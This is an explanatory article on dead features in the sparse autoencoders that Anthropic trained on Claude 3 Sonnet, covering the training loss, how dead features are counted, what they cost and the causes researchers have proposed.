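# Dead features in the sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

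## The three sparse autoencoders and their dead features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name, called features. A dead feature stays at zero over a long stretch of test text, so it takes up room in the SAE without contributing anything. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial language model. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE and about 65% in the largest.

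### What an autoencoder takes apart

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central list is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that first represents the token in the model) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. For one token at one layer, the residual stream is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

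The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely mean much alone. In its announcement of the Sonnet work, Anthropic explained that many neurons together represent each concept, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the study from which the Sonnet project grew, describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

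The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that once concepts outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them also picks up the concepts it overlaps with. Superposition works because concepts are sparse. Most text has nothing to do with bridges or immunology, for example, so two overlapping concepts seldom appear on the same token. The paper gives a minimal case with two concepts stored in a single dimension. Every linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each, but a readout that ends in a ReLU, the function that replaces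 negative numbers with zero, recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. The first layer of an SAE is a readout of this second kind, and the ReLU it needs to separate overlapping concepts also makes dead features possible.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on Sonnet's residual stream halfway through the model. They chose this location because the residual stream is smaller than the model's other internal layers, so training on it takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. Before training, they multiplied all activation vectors by one constant so that the average squared length of a vector equalled $D$, the number of dimensions of the stream, which Anthropic has not published for Sonnet.

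The SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns a scaled activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into one number for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $i$ numbers the features from 1 to $F$, the dictionary size. $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}$ is feature $i$'s row of $D$ learned weights, and $b^{enc}_i$ is its bias, a single learned number. The quantity inside the brackets is the feature's pre-activation. The ReLU passes it on unchanged if it is positive, which means the feature fires, and otherwise outputs zero.

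The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from these numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{b}^{dec}$ is a learned vector added to every reconstruction, and $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$. A feature that does not fire adds nothing to the sum.

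Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \, \lVert \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2 \right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over activation vectors and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a charge on every feature that fires, in proportion to how strongly it fires; the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is. Under this pressure the SAE learns to explain each token with few features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction to close a loophole. Without that factor, training could shrink every $f_i$, lengthen the directions to match, and cut the penalty while leaving the reconstruction as it was.

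When this works, the features are often easy to recognise. One feature in the largest Sonnet SAE fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers forced this feature to a high value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Why a silent feature cannot recover

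Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Write $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ for the pre-activation of feature $i$ and $\ell$ for the loss on a single token. The chain rule gives the gradient for the feature's encoder weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0] \cdot \mathbf{x}\right]$$

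The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. Suppose a feature's pre-activation on some token is −0.3. Raising the bias by 0.01 brings it to −0.29, but the ReLU still returns zero, so the loss doesn't change. If the pre-activation is negative on every token, every term of the average is zero. This is true even if the reconstruction error is enormous and the feature's direction is just what the SAE lacks, because that information is in the first factor, which is multiplied by the middle factor's zero.

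The bias has the same gradient with $\mathbf{x}$ replaced by 1, so it is zero too. On the decoder side, the gradient for one token is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}} = f_i(\mathbf{x})\left(-2(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \lambda \frac{\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i}}{\lVert \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2}\right)$$

which vanishes because $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero. None of the feature's $2D+1$ parameters receives any signal. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the same account in words: a feature gets a zero gradient whenever it fails to fire, and if this happens often enough it can die.

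In many SAEs, changes elsewhere in the network can revive a dead feature. The encoder that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 first subtracts a bias vector from the input, and all the features share that vector. Training keeps adjusting it based on the features that do fire, which can raise a silent feature's pre-activation above zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic activations with a large constant offset. Features whose pre-activations were always negative revived slowly over two million training steps when the shared bias could learn, but stayed dead permanently when it was frozen.

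The Sonnet encoder has no shared input bias, so a feature's pre-activation depends only on its own encoder weights, its own bias and $\mathbf{x}$, which comes from Sonnet, and Sonnet does not change while the SAE trains. Because the optimizer follows a running average of past gradients, a feature's parameters keep changing briefly after it last fires, then stop. A feature that still fires on a very rare token gets a gradient each time that token appears. The missing bias cannot by itself explain the 65%, because the smallest Sonnet SAE used the same encoder and only 2% of its features died.

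### The three runs

The three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features (roughly 1, 4 and 34 million). Templeton and colleagues set the L1 coefficient to 5 and, from a narrow range, picked the learning rate that gave the lowest loss. For the largest run, they chose the number of training steps with a scaling-law analysis, which extrapolates from runs that used less compute to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features fired per token (this average is called L0), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. This 65% is unrelated to the share of dead features in the largest run.

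To count the dead, the team took a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training and looked for features that did not fire on any of them. The paper reports the results as rounded percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Dictionary size | Dead share | Dead features | Alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 21,000 | about 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 1.5 million | about 2.7 million |
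| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 22 million | about 12 million |

The larger dictionaries yielded more alive features, and that number matters because it tracks how rare a concept can be and still get its own feature. But it grew more slowly than the dictionary. Between the first run and the second, the dictionary became four times as large and the number of alive features rose 2.7-fold. Between the second and the third, the factors were 8 and 4.3. Both steps work out to about 60% more alive features for each doubling of the dictionary. Three rounded percentages are thin evidence for a rule, and the runs may have differed in more than size. Still, these figures suggest that returns were already diminishing at 4 million features and continued to diminish at a similar pace up to 34 million, although the bare percentages can give the impression that the method suddenly broke down there.

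Across the three sizes, the training loss fell as the dictionaries grew, even though the share of dead features rose. Templeton and colleagues had used the loss as their guide because dictionaries with a lower loss also tended to do better on other measures, including the number of dead features.

After giving the share of features that were dead in each autoencoder, the authors say they expect that better training may reduce the number of dead features in future experiments. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain why the features died. A version of the paper from May 2026 gives the same three shares.

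### The recipe of April 2024

Templeton and colleagues refer readers to a note published a month earlier in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for the details of training. Its five authors, who also co-wrote the Sonnet paper, present it as a set of improvements on the 2023 method. With large dictionaries, that method had often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many near-copies of the same feature.

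The recipe initializes each decoder direction as a random vector with a small fixed length (0.1 is reasonable) and sets all biases to zero. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, which is called tied initialization, so each feature initially responds to inputs that point in the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the encoder and decoder were initialized randomly and independently, they would have to learn this alignment during training. The two can diverge after the first training step.

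The 2023 method fixed every decoder direction at length one. The new recipe lets the length vary and includes it in the penalty, as in the loss above. The authors believed this was their most important change. The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ now rises linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps of a default 200,000-step run, so features can settle on useful directions before the full penalty applies. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training. The recipe doesn't use weight decay, which shrinks all weights and would alter even a silent feature.

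Anthropic had previously tried two repairs for dead features. Resampling resets the weights of dead features during training, and ghost gradients give those features an artificial training signal. Anthropic said it used neither in the note's training method because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. It had also seen no improvement in the loss from either one. It reported scaling dictionaries up to "single digit millions without issues", on models of various sizes.

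Researchers still use this recipe for small dictionaries. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) follows it closely, including the starting length of 0.1 and the 5% ramp, for SAEs with only four times as many features as activation dimensions.

The Sonnet results are hard to reconcile with the note. The Sonnet SAE with 4 million features falls within the note's range of single-digit millions, yet it ended with 35% of its features dead. Even the 1-million-feature SAE, at about 2%, exceeded the note's figure. A difference in definition cannot explain the gap, because in both cases a feature is dead if it fails to fire on 10 million samples.

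Both documents may still be accurate. The note does not tie its figure of under 1% to a dictionary size, and its tabulated results come from dictionaries of 131,072 features on models with one or four layers. Its remark about single-digit millions comes right after the statement that loss keeps falling as dictionaries grow, so "without issues" may well refer to the loss, which also fell in the Sonnet runs. If so, the case for doing without resampling and ghost gradients rested on SAEs much smaller than the two Sonnet SAEs in which a third and two thirds of the features, respectively, were dead. The Sonnet paper does not discuss the discrepancy or say whether the team reconsidered either method for the larger runs.

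The note's one caution about size is that the initialization probably needs work, because the reconstruction error at the very start of training rises with the number of features, which might cause trouble in a large enough dictionary. The error rises because all biases start at zero, so a typical feature initially fires on about half of its inputs. In a dictionary of millions of features, these small contributions add up and make the first reconstructions overshoot the target.

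## What the count measures and what dead features cost

Templeton and colleagues got the shares of 2%, 35% and 65% from their 10-million-token test. A feature that cannot fire will always fail this test, but a working feature that responds to something very rare will often fail it too.

### What 10 million tokens can miss

A feature's density, $d$, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. If firings are independent of one another, the probability that the feature stays silent through the whole sample is

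$$(1-d)^{10^7} \approx e^{-d \times 10^7}$$

A feature with a density of $10^{-6}$ should fire about ten times in a sample of ten million tokens, and the chance that it never fires and is wrongly labeled "dead" is about 1 in 22,000. That chance rises to 37% at a density of $10^{-7}$, where one firing is expected, and to 90% at $10^{-8}$. These figures are an illustration, not a finding of the Sonnet study. Silence across all ten million tokens suggests that a feature's density is below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, the level at which the chance of complete silence is 5%, but it can't distinguish a density of $10^{-8}$ from zero.

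Firings tend to cluster in real text, which makes misses more likely. An article about a rare mineral may name it several times, while most articles never mention it. If a feature fires in runs of five, the sample contains only a fifth as many separate occasions to detect it, and the chance of a miss rises to 14% at a density of $10^{-6}$ and to 82% at $10^{-7}$. Drawing each token from a different document would weaken this effect.

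There may not be a sharp line between features that cannot fire and features that rarely do. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of features that are dead before training starts, and the result depends on the number of test samples. They treat a feature's pre-activation as a fixed average plus a roughly normal fluctuation. In 100,000 samples, the largest upward fluctuation is about 4.3 standard deviations, so a feature whose average is further below zero than that counts as dead. For 10 million samples, the same formula gives 5.2 standard deviations. A feature whose average is 5 standard deviations below zero would therefore look dead in the shorter test but fire about three times in the longer one.

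Other researchers also count some features that fire rarely as dead. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that a feature firing on fewer than 0.01% of tokens may count as dead, though it adds that the threshold should depend on the setting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also uses a threshold, typically the same figure, $10^{-4}$. A feature at that density would fire 1,000 times in Anthropic's sample. The densities of all the features in an SAE add up to its L0, which was under 300 in the Sonnet runs, so fewer than 3 million features in each SAE can reach $10^{-4}$. By this standard, at least 91% of the largest SAE would be dead. Percentages of dead features from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each paper defines the term.

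*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) measured dead features over windows of 10,000 training steps, or roughly 10 to 50 million tokens, to give rare features time to fire. It also counted the features that did not fire in a single batch, but found this count noisy because it often marked rare features as dead.

A feature that fires only once in several million tokens may detect a rare concept, but it may also just be badly trained. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and looked for dead features over 1 million samples. Dead features were most common in two SAE designs that cap the average number of features firing per sample, when the cap was low. Some of the features counted as dead did still fire, but far too rarely to show up in 1 million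 samples. Rare concepts don't explain this well, because even the rarest direction was set to appear about 500 times in a million samples. They suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

A fixed window is also a harsher test for a larger dictionary, because the same firings are spread over more features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that in SAEs trained at OpenAI, the peak of the feature density distribution, plotted on a logarithmic scale, moves towards rarer firing as the dictionary grows, provided the number of features firing per token stays fixed. In the Sonnet SAEs, an L0 below 300 means that the average density of an alive feature was at most about $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ in the smallest SAE and $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ in the largest. Some of the rise in dead features from 2% to 65% could therefore come from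 the test itself, though the percentages alone do not show how much.

### Rare concepts and the number of alive features

Another experiment in the Sonnet study gives a better idea of how rare a working feature can be. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had their own feature. They gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. Mentioning mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman was not enough to count, while "especially" Feynman was just enough.

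For the quantitative version, the researchers picked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The search made some errors, such as counting every "lead" as the metal.

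The share of concepts with their own feature rose from almost none among very rare concepts to nearly all among common ones. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three SAEs roughly matched.

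Rescaling by dictionary size would have left the midpoints almost a factor of three apart, because the largest SAE has nearly three features for every alive one. Dead features add nothing to coverage, since a feature that cannot fire is never among the five strongest on any prompt. The cut-off falls in proportion to the number of alive features, which Templeton and colleagues speculate may be connected to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. If alive features go to the most common concepts first, doubling their number should halve the frequency of the rarest concept covered.

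These cut-offs can be put back into the formula for the test window:

| SAE | One over the number of alive features | Chance that the test misses a feature of this density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $9.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.006% |
| 4 million | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.5% |
| 34 million | $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 43% |

A sample of 10 million tokens was enough to catch nearly every feature at the edge of coverage in the two smaller SAEs, but not in the largest, whose true cut-off is near $8 \times 10^{-8}$. A sample of 100 million tokens would miss a feature at that cut-off only about once in 5,000 times.

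The 43% probably overestimates real misses, because it uses how often a concept's name appears in place of how often the feature fires. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other bridges and monuments, and if most features are similarly broad, they fire more often than their concepts' names appear. Even so, some of the 22 million features counted as dead in the largest SAE may well work, in which case more than 12 million are alive.

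Even the largest SAE left out much of the information Sonnet can recall. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also cautions that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The borough count therefore measures how finely the SAE divides up Sonnet's knowledge, and combinations of broader features may still represent the other 40% of boroughs.

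### What dead features cost

Most obviously, dead features use compute. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and dead features count as much as live ones. The encoder has to calculate a pre-activation for every feature on every token to determine which ones fire. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips features that don't fire in most other operations, and found that the encoder step then made up much of the remaining compute, while the pre-activations took up much of the memory. Dead features also take up storage. The 22 million in the largest SAE hold about 44 billion weights for every thousand dimensions of Sonnet's residual stream.

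How much training compute was wasted depends on when the features died, which a count taken at the end cannot show. Dead features are easy to remove after training, because deleting a feature that never fires leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But if Anthropic had trained a 12-million-feature SAE instead, and it had followed the trend of the other three, it would have ended with only 5 or 6 million alive features, so Anthropic could not have saved the compute that way.

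Dead features can also make reconstruction worse, since fewer directions are available to describe each token. When Gao and colleagues compared SAEs of the same general design, those trained without measures against feature death had up to 90% dead features and substantially higher reconstruction error. Across different designs, the share of dead features is a poor guide to reconstruction quality. Chaudhry and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, each with 131,072 features and about 128 firing per token. The first explained 66% of the variance, even though 80% of its features were dead and some of the rest were almost exact copies of one another. The second had 39% dead features but explained only 47% of the variance, because it was designed to spread its firings over more features, which made it less accurate.

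An SAE's total feature count overstates its useful size because it includes dead features. An SAE from OpenAI with 16 million features, 7% of them dead, had more alive features than Anthropic's with 34 million. The alive count is a fairer measure, but it is not a count of distinct concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each of the eleven covering something more specific. Some of the growth in alive features therefore came from dividing concepts that a smaller SAE already had. Some came from new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger SAEs that had no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

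### Whether the alive features are any worse

The share of dead features does not directly measure the quality of the live ones. In the Sonnet study, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the explanations to predict when each would fire on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, but they came from the smallest SAE, where only 2% were dead. An SAE with 65% dead features can also contain very clear ones, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the researchers chose that example because it was easy to interpret.

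Simon and colleagues found that high death rates and poor surviving features can occur together. On ESM3, a model of proteins, an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features captured 73 of 187 known biological concepts. After they subtracted the average activation from the inputs, which removed most of the feature death, an SAE with only 2,048 features captured 100. They saw similar improvements on a vision model and on synthetic data. In all of these cases, the activations had a large constant offset, which may have harmed the surviving features directly as well as killing the others. The researchers could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tested, so the result may not carry over to Sonnet.

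An SAE with no dead features can also be a bad one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, on artificial data, a design that picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the previous features left unexplained. It never had dead features, and it reconstructed the activations better than any other design they tested, but its features poorly matched the directions built into the data.

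## Why features die and why larger dictionaries can lose more

Researchers have proposed several causes of dead features: the sparsity penalty, too little training for the number of features, a constant offset in the activations, and activations that vary in only some directions. The three Sonnet SAEs shared a layer and an L1 coefficient, and a cause that was the same in all three runs cannot by itself explain why the share of dead features rose from 2% to 65%.

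### The sparsity penalty

In the 2023 study that led to the Sonnet work, most features in very wide SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the same pattern when he replicated the study. About 60% of the features in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rare features all pointed in almost the same direction, but their decoder directions looked random. A second SAE with a different random start learned the same encoder direction.

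In preliminary notes from February 2024, Anthropic proposed that the rare features had never found a useful decoder direction. On this account, whenever one of them fired, training weakened its response, and its weights shrank towards zero on all of the model's neurons except a few that are weakly active on nearly all text. The 2023 encoder subtracted a bias from its input, which left a nearly constant value at each of those few neurons. Weights with the opposite sign to these constants lower the pre-activation on every token, as a negative bias would. Training could therefore make a feature fire less either by lowering its bias or by using these weights, and using the weights gave all the rare features the same encoder direction. Anthropic thought the L1 penalty killed features before they found a useful direction.

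The loss function shows how demanding the penalty is. If a feature is on the verge of firing, a slightly higher activation lowers the loss only when

$$\mathbf{u}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one. With Sonnet's $\lambda$ of 5, the remaining error along that direction must exceed 2.5. Anthropic scaled the activations so that their typical size along a random direction is about 1. If the values were normally distributed, a random direction would exceed 2.5 on about 0.6% of tokens before the SAE had learned anything. Once other features explain 65% of the variance, the typical error drops to about 0.6, and a random direction passes the threshold on only about one token in 80,000. Real errors are not normally distributed, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a feature without a useful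 direction clearly has less chance of finding one as the others improve.

The penalty and the size of the dictionary could together explain the rise in dead features, since the larger Sonnet SAEs spread a limited number of firings over many more features.

An L1 penalty can kill features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model. The SAEs did not need an L1 penalty because they used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty anyway, a median of 53 out of 3,072 features stayed alive in one set of runs. In another set with the same penalty coefficient, about 63 features still fired per token, so the damage also depends on other training settings.

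Features also die without an L1 penalty. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, and up to 94% of the features died.

### Dictionary size and training length

One set of SAEs from Wang and colleagues closely parallels the Sonnet runs. They trained on the residual stream in the middle of the model and used the same 10-million-token test as Anthropic. Each SAE trained on 800 million tokens. The share of dead features depended on both the dictionary size and the number of features allowed to fire per token:

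| Features firing per token | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 19% |
| 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |

In every row, the share of dead features rises with dictionary size, and in the first row it rises almost as steeply as in Sonnet. One possible reason is that each feature fires less often in a larger dictionary and so gets less training. However, the smallest dictionary with 32 firings per token and the largest with 128 both average about 1.6 million firings per feature over the whole run, yet the first lost 27% of its features and the second lost 0.44%. Average training per feature therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

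Delisle and Tan changed only the width of the dictionary. They trained SAEs from ten random starts at each width, for 20,000 steps each, on activations from the middle of GPT-2:

| Dictionary size | Median alive features | Dead share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,529.5 | 0.4% |
| 3,072 | 2,864 | 6.8% |
| 6,144 | 4,851.5 | 21.0% |

The number of alive features grew 1.87-fold with the first doubling of dictionary size and 1.69-fold with the second, compared with about 1.6-fold per doubling in the Sonnet runs. Delisle and Tan had only 5 million training activations, far fewer than Anthropic, so some of the features they counted as dead may just fire rarely.

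Besides dictionary size, the distribution of GPT-2's activations caused features to die in these runs. About 97% of the variance in the activations at this layer lies along a single direction, because a few tokens produce enormous values. When the researchers removed that direction from the SAE's input, the median run with 3,072 features had no dead features. They tested this only at the standard width, so it is unclear whether the larger dictionary would still have lost features. Raising the number of firings per token from 32 to 128 increased the share of dead features from 3% to 14%, the opposite of the effect in Llama.

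Training length may matter more as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found that, as the compute budget grows, the best number of features rises somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They also reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Larger dictionaries trained at the compute-optimal settings therefore get less data per feature.

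Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until they stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the dictionary size. Going from 1 million to 34 million features multiplies the dictionary size by 32, but with these exponents it multiplies the tokens needed by only 8 to 9.5, so each feature gets between a quarter and a third as much data. They point out that this trend must eventually break down, because the number of tokens per feature would otherwise approach zero.

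Anthropic's default recipe trains an SAE for 200,000 steps of up to 4,096 tokens each, or about 820 million tokens in total. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would come up about 820 times in such a run, and one that appears once in 34 million would come up about 24 times. The largest Sonnet SAE may have been trained for longer.

A new feature fires on about half of its inputs, so it dies only if something pushes its pre-activation below zero on those inputs too. A shortage of data doesn't do this on its own. But if the sparsity penalty does it before a rare concept has appeared often enough in training, the feature never learns that concept.

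### An overshoot at the start

Anthropic's warning that the initial reconstruction error rises with dictionary size points to another way that size could kill features. If the decoder directions start at random angles with length $c$, and tied initialization sets the encoder, the first reconstruction is on average

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \frac{F c^2}{2D}\,\mathbf{x}$$

because about half of the $F$ features fire and each contributes, on average, $c^2/D$ of the original vector. For example, with $D$ at 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and the suggested $c$ of 0.1, the first reconstruction would be about 1.3 times too large with 1 million features, 5 times with 4 million and 41 times with 34 million.

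To correct the overshoot, training has to push down the activations of the features that fire. Some of these features could end up below zero on every token and stay there. Anthropic chose $c$ partly based on the size of the SAE, so the largest run may have started with a smaller value. But even at 0.05, the bottom of Anthropic's range, its first reconstruction would be about ten times too large.

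Simon and colleagues saw a similar loss of features in experiments on synthetic activations. During roughly the first 200,000 steps, training reduced the activations of features that were firing too strongly, and some fell below zero and died. These features fired too strongly because of a large constant offset in the activations, not because of the size of the dictionary.

### A constant offset in the activations

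In some models, a few dimensions of the activations have a large value that barely changes from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every token, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure this effect with the ratio

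$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, a feature's pre-activation is a constant part, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}$, plus a part that varies with the token, $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$. For randomly chosen weights, the probability that the total stays below zero throughout the test sample is

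$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $C$ is the size of the largest expected fluctuation in standard deviations, about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. If $\gamma$ is 1, the formula gives $\Phi(-4.26)$, or about one feature in 100,000. If $\gamma$ is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, it gives $\Phi(-0.284)$, or about 39%. However large the offset, the share cannot exceed 50%, because random weights are as likely to line up with the average vector as against it.

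The researchers checked their predictions on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of features that the ReLU left dead at the start was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The formula predicted too many dead features on some layers, because real activations sometimes have larger extremes than a normal distribution, which can make a feature fire.

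Subtracting the average activation from the input removes its constant offset. In TopK SAEs, this cut the share of features dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on language models with a small offset, such as GPT-2.

The Sonnet encoder did not subtract the average, so an offset could have killed some of its features. But $\gamma$ depends only on the activations, and the formula does not include the dictionary size, so it gives the same dead share for all three SAEs. The 65% in the largest is also above the formula's 50% limit. A feature that never fires cannot recover in the Sonnet encoder, so any features the offset killed at the start would have stayed dead. Only 2% were dead at the end of the smallest run, so the offset probably accounts for no more than about 2% at any of the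 three sizes. With $C$ at 5.2 for 10 million samples, this corresponds to a $\gamma$ of at most about 2.5.

An offset could still kill more features during training. In a TopK SAE, a feature also dies if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. Simon and colleagues derived a second formula for this case, $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. This one does depend on the dictionary size $n$. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 64$, it gives 91% dead for 8,192 features and 98% for 65,536. The Sonnet SAEs use an L1 penalty instead of TopK. The penalty also limits how many features fire, but the paper does not analyse the deaths this causes during training.

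### Activations that vary in only some directions

Subtracting the average still left 58% of features dead after training on Evo1, a model of DNA. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance. Most random features point almost entirely along directions in which the activations hardly vary, so their pre-activations are seldom among the largest.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in language models. They use a measure called effective rank, which counts how many directions the activations vary in, giving less weight to directions with little variation. From the singular values $s_k$ of a matrix of mean-centred activations, it is

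$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when the activations vary along a single line, to 4,096, when they vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, it is 2,506 for the outputs of the attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and 3,611 for the residual stream. SAEs trained on the attention outputs also had more dead features. With 65,536 features and 32 active per token, 87% were dead, compared with 61% on the residual stream.

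The researchers' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts all features in directions where the activations vary most. It finds the main directions of variation in a sample of activations, keeps the top 768 of 4,096, and projects the random starting decoder directions onto them. Tied initialization then sets the encoder to match the decoder. On attention outputs, with 32,768 features and 50 firings per token, this cut the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. AuxK, OpenAI's additional loss for dead features, left 55 dead and gave a slightly higher reconstruction error. Projecting onto random directions made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters.

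At the largest dictionary sizes, the new initialization alone left more dead features than AuxK did, though it still reconstructed the activations better. With 1 million features, the share that were dead fell from 87% to under 1% only when the researchers also replaced Adam, the usual optimizer, with SparseAdam. SparseAdam updates a feature's parameters and running averages only when that feature has a gradient.

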